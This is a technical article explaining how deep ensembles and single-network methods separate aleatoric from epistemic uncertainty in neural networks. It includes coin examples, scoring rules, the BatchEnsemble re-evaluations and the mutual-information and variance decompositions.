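# Deep ensembles and deterministic uncertainty methods: separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural networks

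## Two kinds of uncertainty in a network's prediction

A neural network that classifies images or forecasts quantities usually gives probabilities with its answers, and these can fall short of certainty for two reasons. The outcome may be noisy, so that the same input can lead to different results. This noise produces aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a dice player). The training data may also be too sparse, or too unlike the new input, to settle what that input implies. This lack of knowledge produces epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge). The terms come from risk analysis and reliability engineering and entered machine learning in the mid-2010s. Researchers have since built many methods that try to estimate the two separately. Deep ensembles compare the predictions of several networks, while deterministic uncertainty methods use a single network to compare a new input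 with the training data.

### Two coins

A laboratory has tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair. Nobody has tossed a second coin, which may favour either side by any amount. A sensible forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin.

If each coin is now tossed ten times and lands heads eight times, the forecast for the tested coin stays at 50%, because ten tosses add almost no information to the thousands already made. A forecaster who began by treating every bias of the untested coin as equally likely should raise the forecast for heads from 50% to 75%. More tosses keep improving the estimate of the bias, but the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many. Once the bias is clear, further tosses don't make the forecaster any better at predicting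 a single toss.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome given the input, and more training data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between input and outcome, and more data or a better model can reduce it. The tested coin carries only aleatoric uncertainty, while the untested coin carries both. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the purely epistemic example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give each answer a 50% chance, but could look the word up in a dictionary and remove the uncertainty.

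The two coins also differ in forecasts of several tosses together. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 with the tested coin and 1/3 with the untested one, if every bias is equally likely. For ten heads in a row, the chances are 1/1024 and 1/11. The untested coin's tosses are dependent because they all share the same unknown bias. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warned engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent in this way, and that an analysis that models it as plain noise may miss the dependence. A bridge whose parts were all designed using one mistaken estimate of steel strength is in more danger than one whose parts vary independently.

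### Where the line runs

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen class an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatoric if not. The classification therefore depends partly on what the modeller can do, and uncertainty about the same physical fact can be of either kind. Lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission give the example of a crack spreading through a weld, which depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal. If the weld is picked at random, those conditions follow a statistical distribution and the uncertainty is aleatoric. An inspector could in principle find out the conditions in one particular weld, so that uncertainty is epistemic.

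In machine learning, how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric depends largely on the available inputs. Suppose a classifier has to tell two illnesses apart from body temperature alone, and the temperatures of the two groups of patients overlap. The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric, and more temperature readings would not reduce it. Adding a blood test that separates the groups would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who make this argument with two abstract features, point out that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down.

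The apparent uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. If a designer allows only straight boundaries between two classes, a handful of examples may leave little doubt about the class of a new point. If the designer also allows curved boundaries, some that fit the same examples will put the point in the other class. Strong assumptions make the apparent uncertainty smaller whether or not they are true. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the inputs, the outcomes, the class of models and the source of the data. Once these are fixed, the distinction is reasonably clear, although *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for replacing it with measures derived from a particular decision.

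### What a network puts out

The last layer of a classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 67%, 24% and 9%.

A network for regression, which predicts a quantity such as a price, normally returns a single number and no uncertainty at all. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, followed earlier work in giving the network two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together describe a bell curve over the possible values. For an observed value $y$ they trained it to minimise

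$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

If the predicted variance is too small, the second term becomes very large whenever the predicted mean is wrong, and if the variance is too large, the first term grows. For a given mean, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so the network can learn which inputs have noisier outcomes without noise labels.

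Both kinds of network learn by minimizing log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what actually happened (the regression formula above is log loss for a bell curve, up to a constant). Suppose that 70% of images of a certain blurry kind show cats and 30% show foxes, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61. Giving 50% raises the loss to 0.69, and giving 90% raises it to 0.76. Giving 100% makes the loss infinite, because the network then gives foxes a probability of zero.

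A scoring rule is proper if forecasting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, are both strictly proper. A penalty of one minus the probability given to the right class seems plausible but isn't proper. The best forecast for the blurry images would then be "cat" with 100%, so the network would learn to predict "cat" with certainty even though the images are ambiguous.

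This is the good news about softmax: with enough data, log loss pushes its probabilities towards the real frequencies, and so towards a fair picture of aleatoric uncertainty. But the expected score is an average over the inputs that the data source produces. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write it as

$$S(p_\theta,q)=\int q(x,y)\,S\big(p_\theta,(y,x)\big)\,dy\,dx,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $q$ the true distribution of inputs and outcomes. Wherever $q$ is zero, the prediction has no effect on the score. Training leaves the network's output there to whatever its weights happen to produce.

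In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five softmax networks on the same one-dimensional data and computed the entropy of each output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Where the classes overlapped, all five networks had high entropy. In the gap between the data, the entropy could be low or high, depending on the network. They add that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined in such a gap, because the probability of a label given an input has the probability of the input as its denominator, which is zero there.

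### The missing object

Even a perfectly trained softmax cannot tell the two coins apart. Write $\alpha$ for a coin's chance of heads. The forecast for the next toss is the average of $\alpha$ over everything the forecaster considers possible. For the tested coin, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and so is the average. For the untested coin every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and

$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}.$$

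The correct forecast for both coins is the vector (50%, 50%). Averaging has removed the only difference between the coins, so neither better training nor a cleverer analysis of the vector can recover it.

A second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions, preserves this difference. It is a spike at 50% for the tested coin and flat from 0% to 100% for the untested one. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, use second-order distributions as a common framework for most of the field. Bayesian methods obtain such a distribution from a distribution over the network's weights, ensembles obtain it from the predictions of several networks, and some single networks output its parameters directly.

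A wider second-order distribution should mean more epistemic uncertainty, but it isn't obvious how to measure the width. Variance is a natural candidate, and it gives 0 for the tested coin and 1/12 for the untested one. But suppose a third coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Its variance is 1/4, three times that of the untested coin, about which the forecaster knows nothing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this as a defect of variance, since one could regard the untested coin's flat distribution as the least informed state. One could also reply that a single toss of the third coin would reveal which kind it is, so there is more to learn from tossing it.

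### Calibration and AUROC

A second-order distribution is hard to check against ordinary data, because each training input normally comes with one label and no record of how probable that label was. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the literature relies on substitute tests.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier gives its chosen class a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate overconfidence with two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Two errors are little evidence of overconfidence, since even a calibrated classifier gets about one in six of its 83% predictions wrong. Testing calibration requires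 counting errors over many predictions.

Calibration also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. If someone tosses each coin once from a large bag of untested coins, with every bias equally common, and forecasts a 50% chance of heads every time, about half will land heads. These forecasts are as well calibrated as those for a bag of fair coins, although testing the coins first could have improved nearly every one.

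Researchers often test estimates of epistemic uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of a fox is near out of distribution because it resembles the training data, while a page of handwriting is far out of distribution. A good epistemic score should be higher on such inputs than on familiar ones. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one.

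Suppose three familiar images have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. The unfamiliar image scores higher in every pair except 0.5 and 0.6, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the AUROC.

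AUROC tests whether a score separates inputs from two sources, not whether it measures how much a prediction could improve. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best possible score for separating the sources is the ratio of their densities at the input. That ratio does not depend on what the network predicts or how wrong it is.

### Why the split matters for action

If a system has to answer immediately, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a common Bayesian argument for working with a single probability. The argument is right for a forced bet on either coin, but it weakens when the system can do something other than answer immediately.

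A network that reads medical scans might give two of them a 50% probability of illness for different reasons. One scan shows a borderline shadow of a kind common in the training data, where about half the patients with such shadows were ill. The other comes from a new type of scanner. Collecting and labelling more scans from the new scanner would reduce the network's epistemic uncertainty. More scans of borderline shadows would not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, but a better measurement, such as a sharper image or a biopsy, would help. This difference matters in active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues want the algorithm to avoid inputs with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, since their labels teach the network little. They also worry that detectors of unfamiliar inputs may flag a scan that is ambiguous but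 ordinary.

A third option is to defer to a person, and the right score for choosing which cases to defer depends on the aim. Paplhám and colleagues distinguish two aims. If the aim is to make the fewest errors on the cases the system keeps, it should defer those with the highest total uncertainty, whatever the cause. If the aim is to defer the cases where a better predictor would have done better, only epistemic uncertainty should count. For example, a radiologist with the same picture may do no better than the network on the borderline shadow, but much better on the scan from the new machine.

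### Two ways to estimate the epistemic part

A neural network can fit the same training set in many ways. Near the training examples, the possible fits make similar predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that far from any example, a flexible model could as easily assign a point to one class as to another, so epistemic uncertainty is high there. This suggests measuring either how much the fits disagree about a point or how far the point is from the training data.

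Disagreement within a deep ensemble is one measure of epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting points, and their predictions on an input serve as a sample from a second-order distribution. If all of them give 50%, the input resembles a coin that testing has shown to be fair. If some give 5% and others 95%, the average is still 50%, but the networks have learned different rules, and more data could show which rule is right. This interpretation requires the networks to differ wherever the data allow more than one rule, but networks that share a design and a training set may also share mistakes.

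Epistemic uncertainty can also be estimated from an input's distance from the training data, which needs only one network. Deterministic uncertainty methods take the features that the network computes just before its output layer and measure how far they lie from the features of the training examples, or how dense the training examples are around them. Mukhoti and colleagues justify this measure on the grounds that it behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. It is high for an unseen input far from all the training examples and low once that input joins the training set. The softmax output can still be used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. These methods can fail when the features don't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to represent what makes a page of handwriting different from both. If it maps the page to the same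 place as a cat, the distance will be small and the method will treat the page as familiar.

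## How a deep ensemble is trained and combined

Since at least 1990, researchers have averaged the outputs of several neural networks to make predictions more accurate. In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind proposed using such ensembles to estimate uncertainty as well. The main alternative at the time was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights and is usually harder to implement and slower to train.

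### The recipe

Each member trains by minimizing a proper scoring rule, which is log loss for classification and the Gaussian negative log-likelihood $\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ for regression. Suppose the predicted mean misses the observed value by 3. With a predicted variance of 1, the log term is 0 and the error term is 4.5. A variance of 9, equal to the squared error, lowers the total to 1.6, because the error term falls to 0.5 while the log term rises only to 1.1. A variance of 81 nearly eliminates the error term but raises the log term to 2.2, so the total goes back up to 2.25.

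A network that predicted a training value exactly could lower this loss without limit by shrinking its variance towards zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore pass the variance output through $\log(1+e^z)$, which is always positive, and add a small constant such as $10^{-6}$.

The ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained this way, with $M=5$ as the default. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole training set in its own random order. The training runs are independent, so they can run in parallel on separate machines.

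Older ensemble methods, especially those built from decision trees, often give each member a bootstrap sample instead, which is $N$ examples drawn at random with replacement from a training set of $N$. The chance that a given example is left out is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$ or about 37% for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling is useful if a learner always reaches the same solution from the same data, since all the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks reach different solutions from different starting weights, and they usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrap samples made their results worse. Without bootstrap samples, the members differ only through seed variation, the differences caused by random initialisation and data order.

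The recipe also has an optional step, adversarial training. For each training example, the algorithm computes which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, and adds the changed input with the original label:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The default $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Adversarial training is meant to make predictions change smoothly around the training examples. In the original experiments, it helped ensembles of every size on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks.

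### Combining the members

For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities with equal weights:

$$p(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y \mid x).$$

Suppose one of two members gives the correct class a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. Their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the averaged prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the averaged prediction never has a higher log loss than the members' average. It can do worse than the best member, as it does here, but nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a new input.

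For regression, the members' bell curves add up to a mixture that may have several humps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance, which makes prediction intervals easier to compute:

$$\mu_*=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2.$$

If two members predict prices of 300,000 and 340,000 dollars for the same house, each with a standard deviation of 10,000, the combined mean is 320,000 and the combined standard deviation is about 22,400. The extra variance comes from the gap between the two means, and researchers commonly interpret it as the epistemic part. The single curve peaks at 320,000, although both members assign a low probability density to that price.

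The variance formula weights the spread within members and the spread between them equally. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLEAR* that a fixed ratio may be suboptimal because the two estimates can differ in scale and precision. They build prediction intervals with a separate weight for each component and choose the weights on held-out data.

### The original experiments

The first experiment used a toy problem of 20 points drawn from the curve $y=x^3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Many practitioners at the time trained several networks on squared error and used the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. On this problem, a single network with a learned variance gave better uncertainty estimates than five networks trained on squared error. Five networks with learned variances did better still, especially far from the data.

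The difference was also large on a real dataset for predicting the release year of songs. The 80% prediction intervals from five networks trained on squared error contained only 20% of the test values. These networks had no output for noise, so their spread covered at most the epistemic uncertainty.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then tested ensembles of small networks with one hidden layer on ten regression benchmarks. They compared the results with published ones for two approximate Bayesian methods, including MC dropout, which averages several predictions from one network, each made with a random set of units switched off. The table gives the log loss on four of the benchmarks. Lower is better, and values can be negative because a probability density can exceed one.

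| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 | −0.95 |

Most of the improvement over the squared-error ensembles comes from learning the variance, and increasing from one network to five adds less. The ensemble clearly beat MC dropout on Energy and Kin8nm, while the differences on Boston housing and Concrete are well within the error bars. Its point predictions were sometimes worse, with a typical error on Energy of 2.09, against 1.66 for MC dropout. The authors attribute this to the loss, which optimises the whole predicted distribution and not just the mean. The loss also divides each squared error by the variance, so errors have less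 influence on the mean where the network expects noise.

To test unknown classes, networks were trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested on NotMNIST, a set of letters in images of the same size. The entropy of the averaged prediction should be low on the digits and high on the letters. As members were added, the entropy on the letters rose much faster for the ensemble than for MC dropout, whose predictions for some letters remained almost certain. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Ensembles gave similar results when trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and when trained on the dogs in ImageNet and tested on its other classes. Entropy measures total uncertainty, however, so these tests show that the ensemble became less confident on unknown classes but not how much of the change was epistemic.

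### Cost and the number of members

On the full ImageNet task, which has 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured ensembles of one to ten members:

| Members | Top choice wrong | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Two members give about half of the improvement that ten do, and five give almost nine tenths of it. This is roughly what we would expect if each member's error had an individual part and a part shared by all members, since averaging $M$ members shrinks the individual part to $1/M$ of its size and leaves the shared part unchanged. The formula $0.77+0.19/M$ matches every log loss in the table to within 0.002. If the pattern continued, adding more members would never bring the loss below about 0.77.

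Computation and memory keep growing with each new member, because each needs its own training run and full set of weights, and every input has to pass through it. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on a single graphics processor. One network had 11.2 million parameters and took 15 minutes to train, while an ensemble of four had 44.7 million and took 75 minutes. Running the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

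A user can also distil an ensemble by training one small network to imitate it, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest when memory is limited. But a network that imitates only the averaged prediction loses the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the average does not show how much the members disagree.

### Cheaper variants

MC dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and normally all units are on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on and averaging several passes, each with different units switched off. This saves training time and memory compared with a deep ensemble, but each prediction still takes several passes. Gal and Ghahramani interpret the passes as approximate samples from a Bayesian distribution over the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that such a distribution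 has to depend on the training data, while users often set the dropout rate without reference to it. In that case, they find it more plausible to regard the passes as an ensemble with shared weights.

Snapshot ensembles reduce only the compute needed for training. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) describes how a single run repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The network converges to a solution when the rate is low and moves away towards another when it is high, and the solutions found along the way become the members. Storage and prediction take as much memory and compute as they do for an ordinary ensemble.

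BatchEnsemble, the method that Wen and colleagues introduced, shares most of the weights between members. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$ for all members, and each member has two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Multiplying by $W_i$ gives the same result as scaling the inputs by $r_i$, applying $W$, and scaling the outputs by $s_i$. A graphics processor can therefore compute all the members in one batch.

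A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network contains several subnetworks inside one ordinary network. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) describes a MIMO network with three subnetworks, which takes three unrelated training examples at once and predicts a label for each. The other two examples don't help predict a given label, so training encourages the network to process the three separately. To make a prediction, the user feeds in three copies of the same input in a single pass and averages the three outputs. The three subnetworks reached distinct solutions and often made different predictions. When the researchers gave a network one input and three outputs instead, the outputs were essentially the same.

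### BatchEnsemble re-examined

Wen and colleagues reported that a BatchEnsemble with four members was three times faster at test time than an ordinary ensemble and used a third of the memory, with competitive accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Two re-evaluations from 2026 reached different conclusions about the uncertainty estimates. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used images of house numbers from SVHN as out-of-distribution inputs. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and disagreement is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

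| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement on SVHN | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | – | 89.3% |
| MC dropout, four passes | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.122 | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.010 | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble, four members | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.277 | 92.4% |

BatchEnsemble performed almost the same as a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even about images of a completely different kind. The AUROC is based on the probability of the top class, so it doesn't measure disagreement directly. BatchEnsemble saved little training time, taking 61 minutes against 75 for the deep ensemble, because the researchers showed every example to every member.

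Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights a BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small part of those that separate networks can reach. A small set of weights could still contain very different functions, so their experiment with small fully connected networks on MNIST is more convincing than the proof alone. The BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and made nearly identical predictions, while separately trained networks differed in both. They attribute most of the conflict with Wen and colleagues' 2020 results to scale, since the 2020 study used larger networks and trained them for several times as long.

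In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results on five tabular datasets and two time series. With ten members, BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and generally beat MC dropout. The researchers suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it hard for BatchEnsemble members to become different from one another, but they acknowledge that this can't explain the MNIST result because those networks had no convolutions.

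The relative size of the members' own vectors may be part of the answer. Blørstad and colleagues used hidden layers of 32 units. Two such layers are connected by 1,024 shared weights, while the ten members together have 960 parameters of their own, including each member's offset vector. In the ResNet-18, the members' vectors added less than half a percent to the parameter count.

BatchEnsemble can predict as well as a deep ensemble but give a quite different estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Using a California housing dataset, Blørstad and colleagues moved homes with extreme values of two important features from the training set to the test set. Both methods then had prediction errors of about 0.18 on the rescaled prices, but the average epistemic variance was 0.386 for the deep ensemble and 0.073 for BatchEnsemble.

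### A weather model with two sources of spread

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind that uses a deep ensemble. FGN forecasts temperature, wind, pressure and other variables up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. To represent epistemic uncertainty, the researchers trained four networks of about 180 million parameters each, separately and from different random weights. To represent aleatoric uncertainty, each network receives 32 random numbers at every step, which adjust its internal layers across the whole globe. This noise represents everything about the atmosphere that the input data don't record.

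Each network learns how much the noise should matter by producing two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for every training case. Its loss at each location, for an observed value $y$, is

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}.$$

If the temperature is 20 degrees, two forecasts of 18 have a loss of 2, while forecasts of 18 and 22 have a loss of 0. The loss estimates a strictly proper scoring rule, so on average it is lowest when the forecasts are spread as widely as the real outcomes. FGN's designers can treat this spread as aleatoric because they train the size of the network's random perturbations against observed weather. MC dropout also perturbs a network at random, but its users interpret the resulting spread as epistemic.

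Training each of FGN's four networks took about 490 chip-days on Google's own AI chips. Using four networks instead of one adds almost no computation at prediction time, because a probabilistic weather forecast needs many simulated futures anyway. FGN produces 56 of them by running each network 14 times with different noise, and a single network would have to run 56 times to produce as many.

FGN's forecasts scored 6.5% better on average than those of GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous model, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to the ensemble. Alet and colleagues also tested a single smaller network with 12-hour steps, which beat GenCast by 2.7%. Training it on sequences of up to eight steps raised the margin to 4%. The full model uses four networks instead of one, larger networks and shorter steps, so the remaining gain could come from any of these changes. All the versions keep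 the noise, so its contribution is also unknown.

During validation, the researchers noticed that one of their four networks sometimes produced unstable forecasts, so they replaced it with one trained from a different seed. Keeping it would have affected a quarter of the forecasts.

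## Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two numbers

Researchers usually separate a deep ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by computing the uncertainty of the averaged prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual members. The difference comes from disagreement among the members, and researchers use it as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Classification

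The usual measure of uncertainty for a classifier is entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is the log loss a forecaster should expect if outcomes really follow the forecast $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A prediction of 100% has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two classes.

Write $\bar p$ for the average of the members' predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$. Its entropy, the predictive entropy, measures total uncertainty. The members' average entropy estimates the aleatoric part, since each member's entropy is the uncertainty that would remain if that member were right. The difference is the mutual information $I$, which estimates the epistemic part:

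$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

To get a formula for $I$, replace the $\bar p_k$ outside the logarithm with the average that defines it:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k\bar p_k\log\bar p_k=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\bar p_k.$$

Subtracting the average entropy gives

$$I=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

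The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$, the extra log loss from forecasting $\bar p$ when outcomes follow $p_m$. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so mutual information is zero only when all members predict the same distribution.

The table shows the split for three ensembles, each with two members and two classes. The percentages are the probabilities for the first class, and the uncertainties are in nats.

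| Members | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

The first two ensembles make the same forecast and have the same total uncertainty, but almost all of it is aleatoric in one and epistemic in the other. In the third, the members' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509.

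Mutual information also cannot exceed $\log M$, because $\bar p_k$ is never less than $p_{m,k}/M$. An ensemble of five members can therefore reach at most 1.61 nats, even on a task with 1,000 classes, where the predictive entropy can be as high as 6.9 nats.

### From choosing labels to measuring uncertainty

The split came into common use through active learning. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for the input $x$ whose label $y$ would reveal most about a model's parameters $\theta$. Given the data $D$ collected so far, this is the input with the largest expected drop in the entropy of the parameters:

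$$H(\theta\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta\mid D,x,y)\big].$$

This is hard to compute directly. Models often have many parameters, and the algorithm would have to update the model for every candidate input and every label it might receive. With 1,000 candidates and ten classes, that means 10,000 updates. But the drop is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric: the label reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters reveal about the label. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore rewrite it as

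$$H(y\mid x,D)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid x,\theta)\big],$$

which needs only predictions from the current model. A deep ensemble replaces the average over $\theta$ with an average over its members, which gives the formula for $I$ above.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used the same expression in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to split a prediction's uncertainty into two parts. If the network's weights were fixed, any remaining uncertainty would come from noise, so they called the average remaining entropy aleatoric and the rest epistemic.

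They tested the split on small Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. In one problem, 750 training points formed three clusters, and the noise varied with the input. The epistemic estimate was highest where data were scarce, but the total entropy didn't reveal these regions. The researchers then chose new points to label over 150 rounds, using either the epistemic estimate or the total entropy. The epistemic estimate led to a better final log-likelihood on test data (−1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better). The gain was larger on a simulated system with more complicated noise (1.18 against 0.57). On a third problem, the two measures had a similar shape and gave almost the same result. Some approximations to the distribution over the weights gave a noticeably different split from the most accurate method.

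### Regression

Entropy is less convenient for continuous quantities. Changing the unit of a price from dollars to cents adds $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, to both the total and the aleatoric estimate. Both can also be negative if the prediction is narrow enough. The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians also has no simple formula. Depeweg and colleagues therefore offer a second split based on variance.

If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the variance of the ensemble's combined bell curve separates into two parts:

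$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2)-\mu_*^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

This is the law of total variance. If three members predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.25, the aleatoric part is 0.25, the epistemic part is $(1+0+1)/3$, or 0.667, and the total is 0.917. Standard deviations are easier to interpret because they have the same unit as the outcome, but the two parts no longer sum to the total. Here the aleatoric standard deviation is 0.5, the epistemic one is 0.82, and the total is 0.96.

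The epistemic part is too low on average if the members are a small sample of the networks that training could have produced, because the members are closer to their own mean than to the mean of all those networks. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects this, and raises the estimate in the example from 0.667 to 1. Without the correction, the estimate is too low by a third on average for three members and by a fifth for five. Mutual information has a similar shortfall, because it is roughly proportional to the variance of the members' predictions when they nearly agree.

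The variance split also does not count disagreement about the noise as epistemic uncertainty. If two members predict the same mean but variances of 1 and 9, the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 5. Mutual information is positive in this case, since the two predicted distributions differ.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that they think measures of uncertainty should have, and argued that the entropy split violates several. Their main example is the untested coin, where every chance of heads $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, and the average entropy is

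$$\int_0^1\big[-\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)\big]\,d\alpha=\frac12.$$

Mutual information is therefore only 0.193 nats, or 28% of the total, although the forecaster knows nothing about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum here. Mutual information instead peaks at 0.693 nats for the coin with either two heads or two tails, as variance does.

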